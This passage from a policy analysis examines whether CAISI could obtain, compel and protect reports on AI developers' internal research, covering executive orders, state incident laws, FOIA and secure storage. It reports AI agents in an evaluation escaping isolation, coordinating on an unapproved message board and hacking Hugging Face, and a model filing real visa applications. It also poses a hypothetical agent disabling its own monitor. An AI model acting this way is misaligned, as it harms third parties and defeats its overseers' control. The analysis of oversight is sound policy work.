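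The two pieces of evidence are about ten months apart and don't contradict each other. CAISI could have contributed to real fixes in 2025 and played a smaller part in 2026, when it lost two directors. Published credits could also understate its work in both years. The fixes concerned the security of AI systems. NIST's description of the 2025 accounts and Transformer's description of the cards don't mention CAISI learning how a company organizes its research.

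### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that he had rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than CAISI, in charge of its section on frontier models. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but the three agencies are to consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce through the director of NIST.

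The lead agencies have two tasks in that section. The first is to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting a list of officials that doesn't include the director of NIST. The second is to set up a voluntary framework for developers. A company can use the framework to ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered, to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to help choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or preclearance.

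In one respect, the framework goes further than what is known of CAISI's agreements. A company that asks about a model under development tells the government about it early, perhaps during training. The 30 days are also counted back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the general release. But a company's use of a model for its own research is not a release, so a developer could run a covered model internally for a year and comply with the framework by giving the government access for only the last 30 days.

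The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the framework may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The answers would contain research information more sensitive than most of what CAISI is known to get. But they would still be about how the company built one model, and they could be complete without mentioning whether people or AI agents had chosen its architecture and data.

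It is also unclear how much of this would reach CAISI. The order has companies give access to "the Federal Government" and leaves the rest to the framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the reviews might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, because much of the government's technical expertise is there, and Transformer cites reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was pursuing. Both are plausible, because the Treasury Department has no comparable team for testing models. CAISI would then be doing technical work for other agencies, which is the third role it might play with research reports, and what it saw would depend on what those agencies passed on.

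The framework might answer the question. The agencies had until August 1 to design it, but on September 9 a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still urging the president to publish it. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury, to which companies can send information about software flaws so that they can be patched. It has no evident use for figures on automated research.

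### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and it adds no new legal duties. Each company promises four layers of oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and has controls to stop them from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

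The first layer is closer to internal research than anything in CAISI's agreements, because it begins during training. An auditor who checked those controls thoroughly would have to ask what the models do inside the company, how much freedom they have, and who monitors them. The resulting report might contain much of what an internal research report would cover on risk management, but it goes to the board, and the accord names no government recipient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two companies' audits might therefore be hard to compare even if CAISI obtained both.

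The accord and the CAISI agreements also cover different sets of companies. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are in both, so these four developers have agreed to CAISI's tests and promised an outside audit. Microsoft has an agreement but didn't sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the companies that NIST and Axios named in May as having agreements.

A company can send CAISI a copy of its auditor's report, though for now doing so would be voluntary. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and they could agree there that all of them should share their audits with CAISI. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

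### Does any of this cover internal research?

Tests of a model can't show how its developer uses it, so CAISI would also need the agreements to cover information about the company's research. They are not publicly known to cover any internal research data. The nearest thing is NIST's remark that the 2026 agreements "support information-sharing", which in context is meant to improve products and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. A company could reasonably read that as covering its test results but not its staffing. One bill before Congress would add research metrics to the agreements, which suggests its drafters think the agreements don't include them now.

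CAISI may well know more than this informally. Its staff work with the companies' engineers, and someone who spends weeks testing a model will hear things about how the company uses it. The 2024 memoranda also provide for joint research, which can give outsiders more access to a company than testing does. But informal knowledge is patchy, and CAISI couldn't easily use it to compare companies or brief a senior official, since it would have no figures and perhaps no permission to repeat what it had heard.

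Some companies have made research data public. Anthropic published its 26% figure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that the company decided to publish how its models' perplexity has improved over time, "despite its competitive sensitivity". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. The change in these scores over time is evidence about the pace of research, but not about how much of that pace is due to AI. OpenAI hopes that publishing the scores will help establish a shared measure of progress, because it has been making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

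A central recipient could help with that problem. CAISI could ask all five companies for the same curve, calculated the same way, and tell each of them roughly where the others stood without revealing the numbers. There is no public sign that it has asked. It wouldn't need a new law, since NIST describes the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances, and two of the five companies have already renegotiated once. If the companies were willing, the next amendment could add a page of research metrics. Anthropic and OpenAI might agree to share figures like those they already publish, but either would be much less likely to volunteer the drivers of its progress, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

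CAISI's existing access would be most useful for checking reports from other sources. If a company reported that its models couldn't yet run experiments without close supervision, CAISI could compare this with its own tests of the same models, including versions without safeguards. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask more questions. A model that fails the tests is probably not running the company's research, but if a model passes, CAISI would have to rely on the company to say whether it is.

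## Can CAISI require a company to report?

CAISI can ask a developer for an internal research report but cannot require one, because no act of Congress gives it that power. The federal government has made only one serious attempt to require AI companies to report, and it assigned a different office to collect the reports.

### What Congress has authorized

The NIST Act, which sets out the agency's functions, is mostly about measurement, research and cooperation with industry. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section that directs NIST to advance AI standards and guidelines and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. The provision closest to internal research reports directs NIST to write guidance on data-sharing arrangements between industry and government. Congress specified that these arrangements should be voluntary.

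None of this lets NIST demand information from a company, but Congress has given it such a power in another field. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, authorizes NIST to investigate deadly building failures and subpoena witnesses and evidence. NIST still doesn't regulate builders, so Congress could give it a similar power over AI developers without making it their regulator.

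CAISI's position is weaker than NIST's because its responsibilities are "not currently codified", as Transformer puts it. They come from the commerce secretary's task list and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, President Trump used the plan to "task" the center with working with American developers. A president or secretary can tell CAISI's staff what to work on, but neither can impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has granted the power to do so. In keeping with this limit, the agreements that CAISI is to establish under the task list are *voluntary*. A later secretary could also rewrite the list without asking Congress.

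A developer that sends CAISI nothing therefore breaks no federal reporting law. It has no deadline, and if it does report, it can answer three of CAISI's ten questions and ignore the rest.

A general federal law does make it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the executive branch, even voluntarily. But the law would be hard to use against a statement that is misleading but technically true, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". It also gives companies a small reason not to report, because a company that volunteers a report takes on a slight legal risk that a silent company avoids.

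NIST's plans for AI incidents show what it can do with its existing powers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a revision of the agency's incident-response guide, a new community of interested organizations, and a study of what information-sharing and reporting should cover. These efforts could make reports better and more consistent, but they can't require anyone to submit one.

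### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 because there was no AI law to use. The act gives the president certain economic powers for national defense. It lets the government collect information from companies about industrial capacity, and people who willfully refuse can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order told the Commerce Department to use the act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training activities, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests.

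Developers were starting to report by the end of January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Commerce Department declined to say which companies the requirement covered. Industry groups objected that a government review process would slow innovation.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control regulator, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Companies above a threshold of computing power would have had to report quarterly on their development of frontier models and large computing clusters, on cybersecurity, and on tests for dangerous capabilities. The bureau had already run a pilot survey of developers, according to Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*.

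The rule's legal basis was reasonably good. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says in TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models* that the bureau was "clearly operating within its mandate" in collecting data on the state of the industry. He thought the legal basis was weaker where the rule relied on the risk of foreign adversaries exploiting American models. Castro's argument would comfortably apply to AI R&D automation, since the speed at which a company can produce better models is a fairly direct measure of industrial capacity. The proposal didn't single out automation, but it did include development activities, which CAISI's agreements are not publicly known to cover.

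Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule, and it appears never to have done so. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a reporting bill in June 2026. His announcement, carried in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning about AI incidents.

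The bureau, not NIST, would have collected the reports. NIST would have written guidance for the safety tests whose results companies had to send. Because the two offices belong to the same department, this would have been a natural way for CAISI to analyze reports that the bureau had the power to demand.

A president could probably revive the arrangement without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Defense Production Act. Trump seems unlikely to do so. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the May draft of his own order would only have set up a voluntary framework, yet he pulled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, saying he didn't want a regulatory "blocker".

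### Who had to be told about Hugging Face?

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and that the agents had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

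OpenAI had no legal duty to tell CAISI, and probably none to tell any other federal body. Laws on reporting cyberattacks mostly place the duty on the victim. A 2022 act, for example, provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks on their own systems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Such laws may not cover a company whose AI system caused the incident, even though that company has the agents' logs. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents addresses this mismatch. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it distinguishes a cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source.

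California and New York have gone further. According to Tam's *United States*, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so only California's law could have applied in July. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If SB 53 covered the break-in and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report to the state was due on August 4. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

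The Institute for Progress says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. For California, whether that is right depends on how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the break-in meets these conditions.

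The definition also includes a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is harder to rule out. The definition exempts evaluations designed to elicit this behavior, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption may not have applied. But agents can get around their isolation without deceiving anyone. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties.

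The institute's claim is therefore probably right about California, though less certain than it sounds. It's more likely to be right if "disclose" means telling the public, because the state receives these reports in confidence. New York's law would probably raise the same question about deception, since lawmakers brought it closer to California's in 2026.

SB 53 also requires something more like an internal research report. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally quarterly, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't get the underlying evaluation data and has no independent way to verify the summaries. The law also doesn't define which changes to an internal system require an updated disclosure between reports. Still, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of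 up to $1 million for a violation. The Office of Emergency Services therefore has a stronger legal claim to information about OpenAI's internal models than CAISI does.

### The White House says reporting is not optional

In October 2026 the White House asserted a federal duty to report after a smaller incident at Anthropic. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the Philadelphia police also received a false report of a killing, and that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic itself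 reported them to the government.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It called this a national security duty and said it was not voluntary. But according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, there were no details on how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. Press accounts also mention no statute behind the statement. Without one, the statement is a forceful request, though developers may well comply anyway to stay on good terms with the administration.

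Clayton seems to want something firmer than voluntary reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

CAISI may not be the main recipient even then. The task force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design how companies report incidents. Under the voluntary practices that CAISI helped publish the next day, a company should first make any legally required reports. It can then voluntarily tell CAISI and the National Security Agency about incidents and near misses, and explain why the agents acted as they did. These explanations could be more useful to CAISI than a notice that someone's system was compromised, but CAISI would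 have to rely on companies' goodwill to get them.

All of this concerns incidents, so a company whose agents ran every experiment without mishap would have nothing to report, even though its research would be of great interest to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to close this gap by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, but *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) still described this as a proposal in late October.

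### Is it better to ask or to require?

Developers have disagreed about what the government should require of them. In March 2025, Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported that Google had urged the government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements", while Anthropic wanted developers to be required to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would require incident reports to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

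Voluntary reporting can be faster and more candid than mandatory reporting. An engineer who notices something odd can call CAISI the same afternoon and admit that nobody understands it yet. If the law fined companies for late or inaccurate reports, their lawyers would want to review the wording first and would probably remove the guesses, which may be the most informative part. Anthropic, for example, showed METR its franker, private risk report even though no federal law required it to.

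But lawyers will be involved in voluntary reporting too. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider running incident investigations under their lawyers' direction to preserve legal privilege. It also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has reason to be guarded with CAISI, even though CAISI can't fine it.

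The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks, because a company has to notice a problem before it can report it. Anthropic apparently took about four months to discover the visa application from May. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause of the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. A reporting deadline would not have shortened either delay, though it might make companies report faster once they know about a problem.

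The main objection to a voluntary system is that the company with the most to hide can choose not to report. Outsiders would eventually notice many problems with a public product, but Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no signals for outsiders to notice. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols and results go to the regulator before a drug is sold.

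Suppose four of five developers tell CAISI that agents run about a third of their experiments, and the fifth sends nothing. The fifth may have little automation and see no point in reporting, or it may be far ahead and not want its rivals or the government to know. CAISI couldn't tell which. If the company was far ahead, the other four reports would lead officials to underestimate how fast frontier AI was advancing.

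A legal duty to report would help with this even if nobody inspected the companies. The fifth developer would have to file something and could be punished if the filing were false, whereas under a voluntary system it can't be punished for staying silent. The duty would also be fairer to candid companies, which now risk criticism and the loss of secrets while silent competitors avoid both.

Even officials who can compel disclosure may not know what to demand if they can't see inside a company. Kwon and Casper give the example of a 2025 federal bill that would let regulators request code and model weights. The regulators would first need to know which companies to investigate, and they would have few clues when a system is used only inside the company.

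American aviation uses both approaches. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately. Pilots can also report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they report an accidental violation promptly, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA could otherwise punish them.

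CAISI could now collect candid explanations from AI developers, as NASA does from pilots. But developers face little federal punishment for staying silent, so they have less reason than pilots to come forward. Requiring them to file a short report with a few defined figures would change this. The reports could go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has experience collecting such filings.

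## Could CAISI keep the reports confidential?

CAISI could probably keep most of an internal research report from journalists and competitors, whether a company volunteered it or the law required it. There are fewer limits on who else in the government could read the report, and almost nothing is public about how securely CAISI could store it.

### What the public can ask for

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives "any person" the right to request a federal agency's records. Under the Act's text in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, only intelligence agencies must refuse requests from foreign governments, so a rival developer or an embassy could send CAISI a request. The agency has 20 working days to decide, although many requests take much longer. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The judge decides the question afresh and can read the records in private, and the agency has to justify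 its refusal.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions, and two matter most here. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential" (a company counts as a person). Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the information or describe fairly specifically what to withhold. A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite exemption 3 explicitly, so any secrecy clause in the AI bills now before Congress would have to do this to qualify. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, a page by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, there are "literally hundreds" of exemption 3 statutes.

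When part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. It may withhold exempt information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The harm test doesn't apply to Exemption 3 material.

### What counts as confidential?

FOIA doesn't define "confidential", and for 45 years the courts made companies prove more than the word's ordinary meaning requires. The Justice Department describes this history in its guidance to agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that business information was confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would substantially harm the company's competitive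 position.

The same court made an exception in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. The case is the closest precedent for a voluntary report to CAISI because it concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry body had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission keep them private. The court held that an agency could withhold any commercial information that a company had volunteered and didn't customarily publish. Information that the government had required still had to meet the 1974 test. Until 2019, a company could therefore get more secrecy for a report it volunteered than for one the law required.

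The Supreme Court ended this difference in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food-stamp payments. The department refused, but a district court found the predicted competitive harm too speculative and ordered the release. The department didn't appeal, but a grocers' trade group did, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It held that information qualifies at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It also saw no persuasive reason for the word to mean different things for voluntary and required submissions.

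The decision weakens an otherwise good objection to mandatory reporting. Under the old test, a developer that had to file its automation figures might have needed expert witnesses to show how publication would harm it. Now it mainly has to show that it keeps the figures private. But the grocers won only because they took over a case that the government had given up, so a developer shouldn't assume that CAISI would defend its secrets through every appeal.

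The Court left open whether the government's assurance is necessary. Justice Department training slides show that the government had argued for two separate ways to qualify, one based on how the company treats the information and the other on whether the agency received it in confidence. If courts adopt that view, it will be enough that the company itself keeps the information secret.

The account of an incident is harder to protect than the figures. The share of experiments that agents run is clearly commercial information, but a description of an agent switching off its monitor is less obviously so. In 1987, in an earlier round of the *Critical Mass* litigation, the D.C. Circuit accepted that nuclear safety reports were commercial, partly because news of safety problems could affect the utilities' fortunes. In 2023, in a case about suppliers of an execution drug, the court held that the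 commercial consequences of disclosure do not by themselves make information commercial. An AI company could still argue that the account reveals how its research systems work. I expect that argument to succeed for the technical details and perhaps fail for the bare fact that something went wrong.

FOIA's exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, removes most of that choice for business secrets. It forbids federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Anyone who violates it loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least as much information as exemption 4, though it doesn't count as an exemption 3 statute. Prosecutions are rare,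 and the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the act. But a company can ask a court to block an agency's planned release as unlawful, in a "reverse-FOIA" suit.

### One report by three routes

Suppose a developer sends CAISI a twelve-page report in November 2026. According to the report, agents designed 40% of the company's experiments that quarter. It lists the agents' permissions and describes an incident in which one of them switched off its own monitor. One page repeats figures from the company's blog. In January, a journalist asks CAISI for every report it has received on automated research.

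If the report came as a voluntary letter, NIST would normally tell the company about the request and ask for its views. Officials could then work through the three questions in the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide* for determining whether commercial or financial information is confidential. The first is whether the company customarily keeps the information private, which it does, except for the page from the blog. The guide also allows officials to consider industry practice, so the journalist could point out that Anthropic publishes a similar percentage. That argument would be stronger if most developers did the same.

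The next question is whether CAISI promised confidentiality. The Justice Department would accept an explicit promise, such as a notice on the agency's website, or one implied by a long history of protecting similar records. If CAISI made neither, the information would still count as confidential under the department's guide unless CAISI had indicated that it would publish the report. A court might disagree, because the Supreme Court left open whether a promise is required, so the company should get one in writing before it sends anything.

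NIST might also have to explain what harm it foresees from disclosure. Lower courts have disagreed about how this requirement applies to exemption 4, partly because the Trade Secrets Act may already prohibit the disclosure. NIST could easily explain the harm in releasing the list of permissions, which would be valuable to an intruder. It would have more difficulty with the 40% figure, because Anthropic has published its own figure of 26% without obvious damage.

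The journalist would probably get the blog page, some headings, and perhaps a sentence acknowledging the incident, with much of the rest redacted. If NIST decided to release more, the company could bring a reverse-FOIA suit to block the release. In *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (2022), Castellano advises any company that gives the government confidential information to consider in advance whether it might reach competitors or the press.

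The company could instead supply the same report under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a research project. A statute in Title 15 of the U.S. Code provides that no confidential commercial information obtained from the partner through the research "shall be disclosed". Because the statute sets no time limit and gives the laboratory no discretion, the information should fall under exemption 3 as well as exemption 4.

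The journalist would get roughly the same pages as before, because the CRADA statute uses exemption 4's definition of confidential information and the blog page still wouldn't qualify. But NIST would no longer have to show harm, and it couldn't choose to release the protected parts. The protection may also extend beyond FOIA. According to Midpage's summary of *Hitkansut v. United States*, the court held that the clause blocks discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence, and can cover information that a partner provided before signing. The clause wouldn't protect the company's own copy of the report in a lawsuit.

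This protection applies only if the report is connected to the research. The statute defines a CRADA by its contribution to "specified research or development efforts", so a quarterly filing with no joint project probably wouldn't count. A project to develop standard measures of AI R&D automation, using the companies' reports as data, would fit much better. CAISI already uses CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces one with a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data held by different organizations.

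It isn't public whether the five testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST called the two from 2024 memoranda of understanding, but they could still be CRADAs, since the statutory definition covers "any agreement" with the right features. The statute requires each agency to keep a record of its CRADAs, so NIST could easily clear this up.

CAISI's own findings would have weaker protection than the report. If CAISI used the report to calculate that the company's progress had doubled, that conclusion would come from CAISI, not the company. The statute lets the laboratory's director protect commercially sensitive research results for up to five years after their development, or up to 30 years if the agency decides that the nature of the information requires it. A finding from December 2026 might therefore become available in December 2031, with the company's confidential figures still blacked out.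 Until then, FOIA's exemption 5 might also protect CAISI staff's drafts and advice.

The strongest protection would come from a law that required the report and had its own secrecy clause. If the clause cited exemption 3 and covered the whole report, NIST could refuse the journalist's request without asking how the company treats each figure. In court, the dispute would be about whether the clause covered the document. NIST could withhold even the page that is already public on the blog if Congress had written the clause broadly enough.

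Such a clause has several precedents. Sematech was a research consortium of American chip companies that received Defense Department funding. The Sematech law (U.S. Code's *Protection of information*) exempts information that the government obtained in confidence from the project from FOIA entirely. It also bars Defense Department officials from disclosing the companies' trade secrets except as their agreement allows. A regulation for a Commerce Department program, PocketLaw's *Protection of confidential information* (1990), similarly exempts information about the business operations of companies that received research funding. The Defense Production Act also has a secrecy clause, which could have protected the reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to collect. No existing law gives AI developers' reports to CAISI this kind of protection.

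Congress can also make a secrecy clause too broad. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission a FOIA exemption for certain information from the firms the agency regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) records that by September the exemption had raised enough concern for a House committee to schedule a hearing. Congress repealed it in October, less than three months after creating it. A clause for internal research reports would be more likely to survive, and more useful to the public, if it protected the companies' data but let CAISI publish its own conclusions.

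### Who else in the government could read it?

FOIA governs release to the public and places almost no limits on what one federal agency gives another. The Trade Secrets Act applies to officials, but it allows disclosures that the law authorizes, and agencies generally regard sharing for an official purpose as lawful. A voluntary letter to CAISI could therefore reach the NSA or the Department of Energy without the company's permission. If CAISI gave it to the Federal Trade Commission, the FTC could use the company's candid account of an incident as a lead in investigating the company.

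The CRADA statute might be a stronger barrier, because its ban on disclosure has no stated exception for other agencies. If the ban is broad enough to block discovery in a lawsuit, as in *Hitkansut*, a company could argue that it also stops CAISI from passing a report to the NSA. But Congress may have meant to ban only disclosure outside the government. A company and CAISI could avoid the argument by agreeing on which agencies may see a report and what each may use it for. The testing agreements presumably allow some sharing already, since other agencies' evaluators take part in CAISI's tests.

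Congress has already limited how agencies may use some of the information they receive. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. The information is exempt from FOIA, and agencies generally can't use it against the company in a civil case without the company's written consent. A similar rule for research reports would address the FTC problem and probably make companies more candid. But a regulator might then know about a violation and have to prove it from other evidence.

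Congress has a better claim to the reports than the public does. FOIA's exemptions are "not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains that an agency can't refuse Congress by citing an exemption, though it might have another ground, such as executive privilege. The executive branch reads the provision as covering the two chambers and their committees, and treats a member who asks alone much like any other requester. Agencies often negotiate closed briefings or supervised reading with committees, which would suit these reports.

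CAISI would have little control over a report once a committee had it. Congress isn't subject to FOIA, so a journalist couldn't use it to get the committee's copy, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a debate or hearing. A senator could read out the 40% figure and the company would have no legal remedy. The main restraints would be committee rules and the committee's wish to keep receiving reports.

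Within the White House, the law that applies to a report depends on which office has it. FOIA covers the Executive Office of the President, but courts have excluded the president's closest advisers. Three CAISI officials are due to report to the heads of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which both receive FOIA requests. A September court filing by the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) describes requests it sent to both offices in August. The cyber director's office assigned its request a tracking number but warned that, because of limited resources, it would take more than 20 days to respond. A report that went to the president's personal staff would generally be subject to the Presidential Records Act instead, and the public can't request those records until five years after the president leaves office.

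A copy at the White House is therefore unlikely to make the report easier for the public to obtain. A company might worry more about political use, for instance if an adviser who was in talks with a competitor saw the company's unreleased results. Disclosing those results to the competitor could violate the Trade Secrets Act. But if the adviser had an official reason to see the report, neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act would clearly prevent the commerce secretary from sharing it with the White House.

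CAISI could also share reports with the UK AI Security Institute, since the two do some testing together. British law would then govern requests for the institute's copy. A company that is comfortable with joint testing might still object to CAISI sharing its research reports, and if it objects, it should say so in its agreement.

### Where would CAISI store the reports?

CAISI's published task covers only unclassified evaluations, and the classified environments that NIST mentioned in May could belong to other agencies. Nothing public shows whether CAISI has its own classified network or secure rooms, how many of its staff hold security clearances, where it keeps companies' documents, or whether an outside inspector has checked those arrangements. An outsider therefore can't conclude that CAISI's security is good, though these gaps don't show that it is poor, since a careful agency wouldn't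 publish all of this.

CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are weak evidence for or against its ability to keep the reports confidential. A tester can often query a model on the developer's own servers, without storing the model or learning much about how the company made it. But CAISI would have to hold five companies' research reports for years, and together they would be a better target for a foreign intelligence service than any one company's report.

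Most reports would probably start out unclassified. A company's sensitive document can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls the information and an authorized official decides that its release could damage national security. Classification would bring the report under FOIA's exemption 1 and require stricter storage. It would also make the report harder to use, because CAISI staff without clearances couldn't read it, and those with clearances couldn't freely discuss the classified version with the company's engineers.

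NIST should know how to protect sensitive but unclassified records, since it writes the security standards that civilian agencies have to follow. Those standards sort computer systems by how much damage a breach would cause, and a system holding these reports should probably be in the highest category. NIST hasn't said which category CAISI's systems are in. The Commerce Department's record is a reason to ask. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account through a breach at Microsoft. It is safest to assume that a report sent to CAISI as an ordinary email attachment could be stolen in the same way.

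CAISI could reduce the risk of disclosure by not keeping the most sensitive material. Its staff could read the full report at the company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, and take away only short notes. A document that the agency never takes is generally not an agency record, so FOIA wouldn't apply to it. CAISI would then depend on the company to keep old reports unchanged, but it could detect edits by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

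CAISI could also use OpenMined's technology to send a calculation to the company, run it on the company's records, and receive only the answer. That could work well for a defined figure, such as the share of experiments that agents designed. It would work less well for investigating an incident, such as an agent switching off its monitor, because an investigator wouldn't know in advance what to calculate. NIST describes the OpenMined agreement as research, and there is no public sign that CAISI has used such methods to collect reports on internal research.

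Staff turnover is harder to solve with software. The Trade Secrets Act refers to federal officers and employees, so it may not cover someone who leaves CAISI for a rival developer and talks about what they read. Laws against stealing trade secrets would still apply, but it is difficult to prove that a former official's idea came from a competitor's report. CAISI also cannot promise on its own to delete everything after a year, because federal law lets agencies destroy records only on approved schedules. Before sending a report, a developer could reasonably ask who will have access to it, which system will hold it, and how long CAISI has to keep it.

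## Does a standards and innovation mandate suit a recipient of risk reports?

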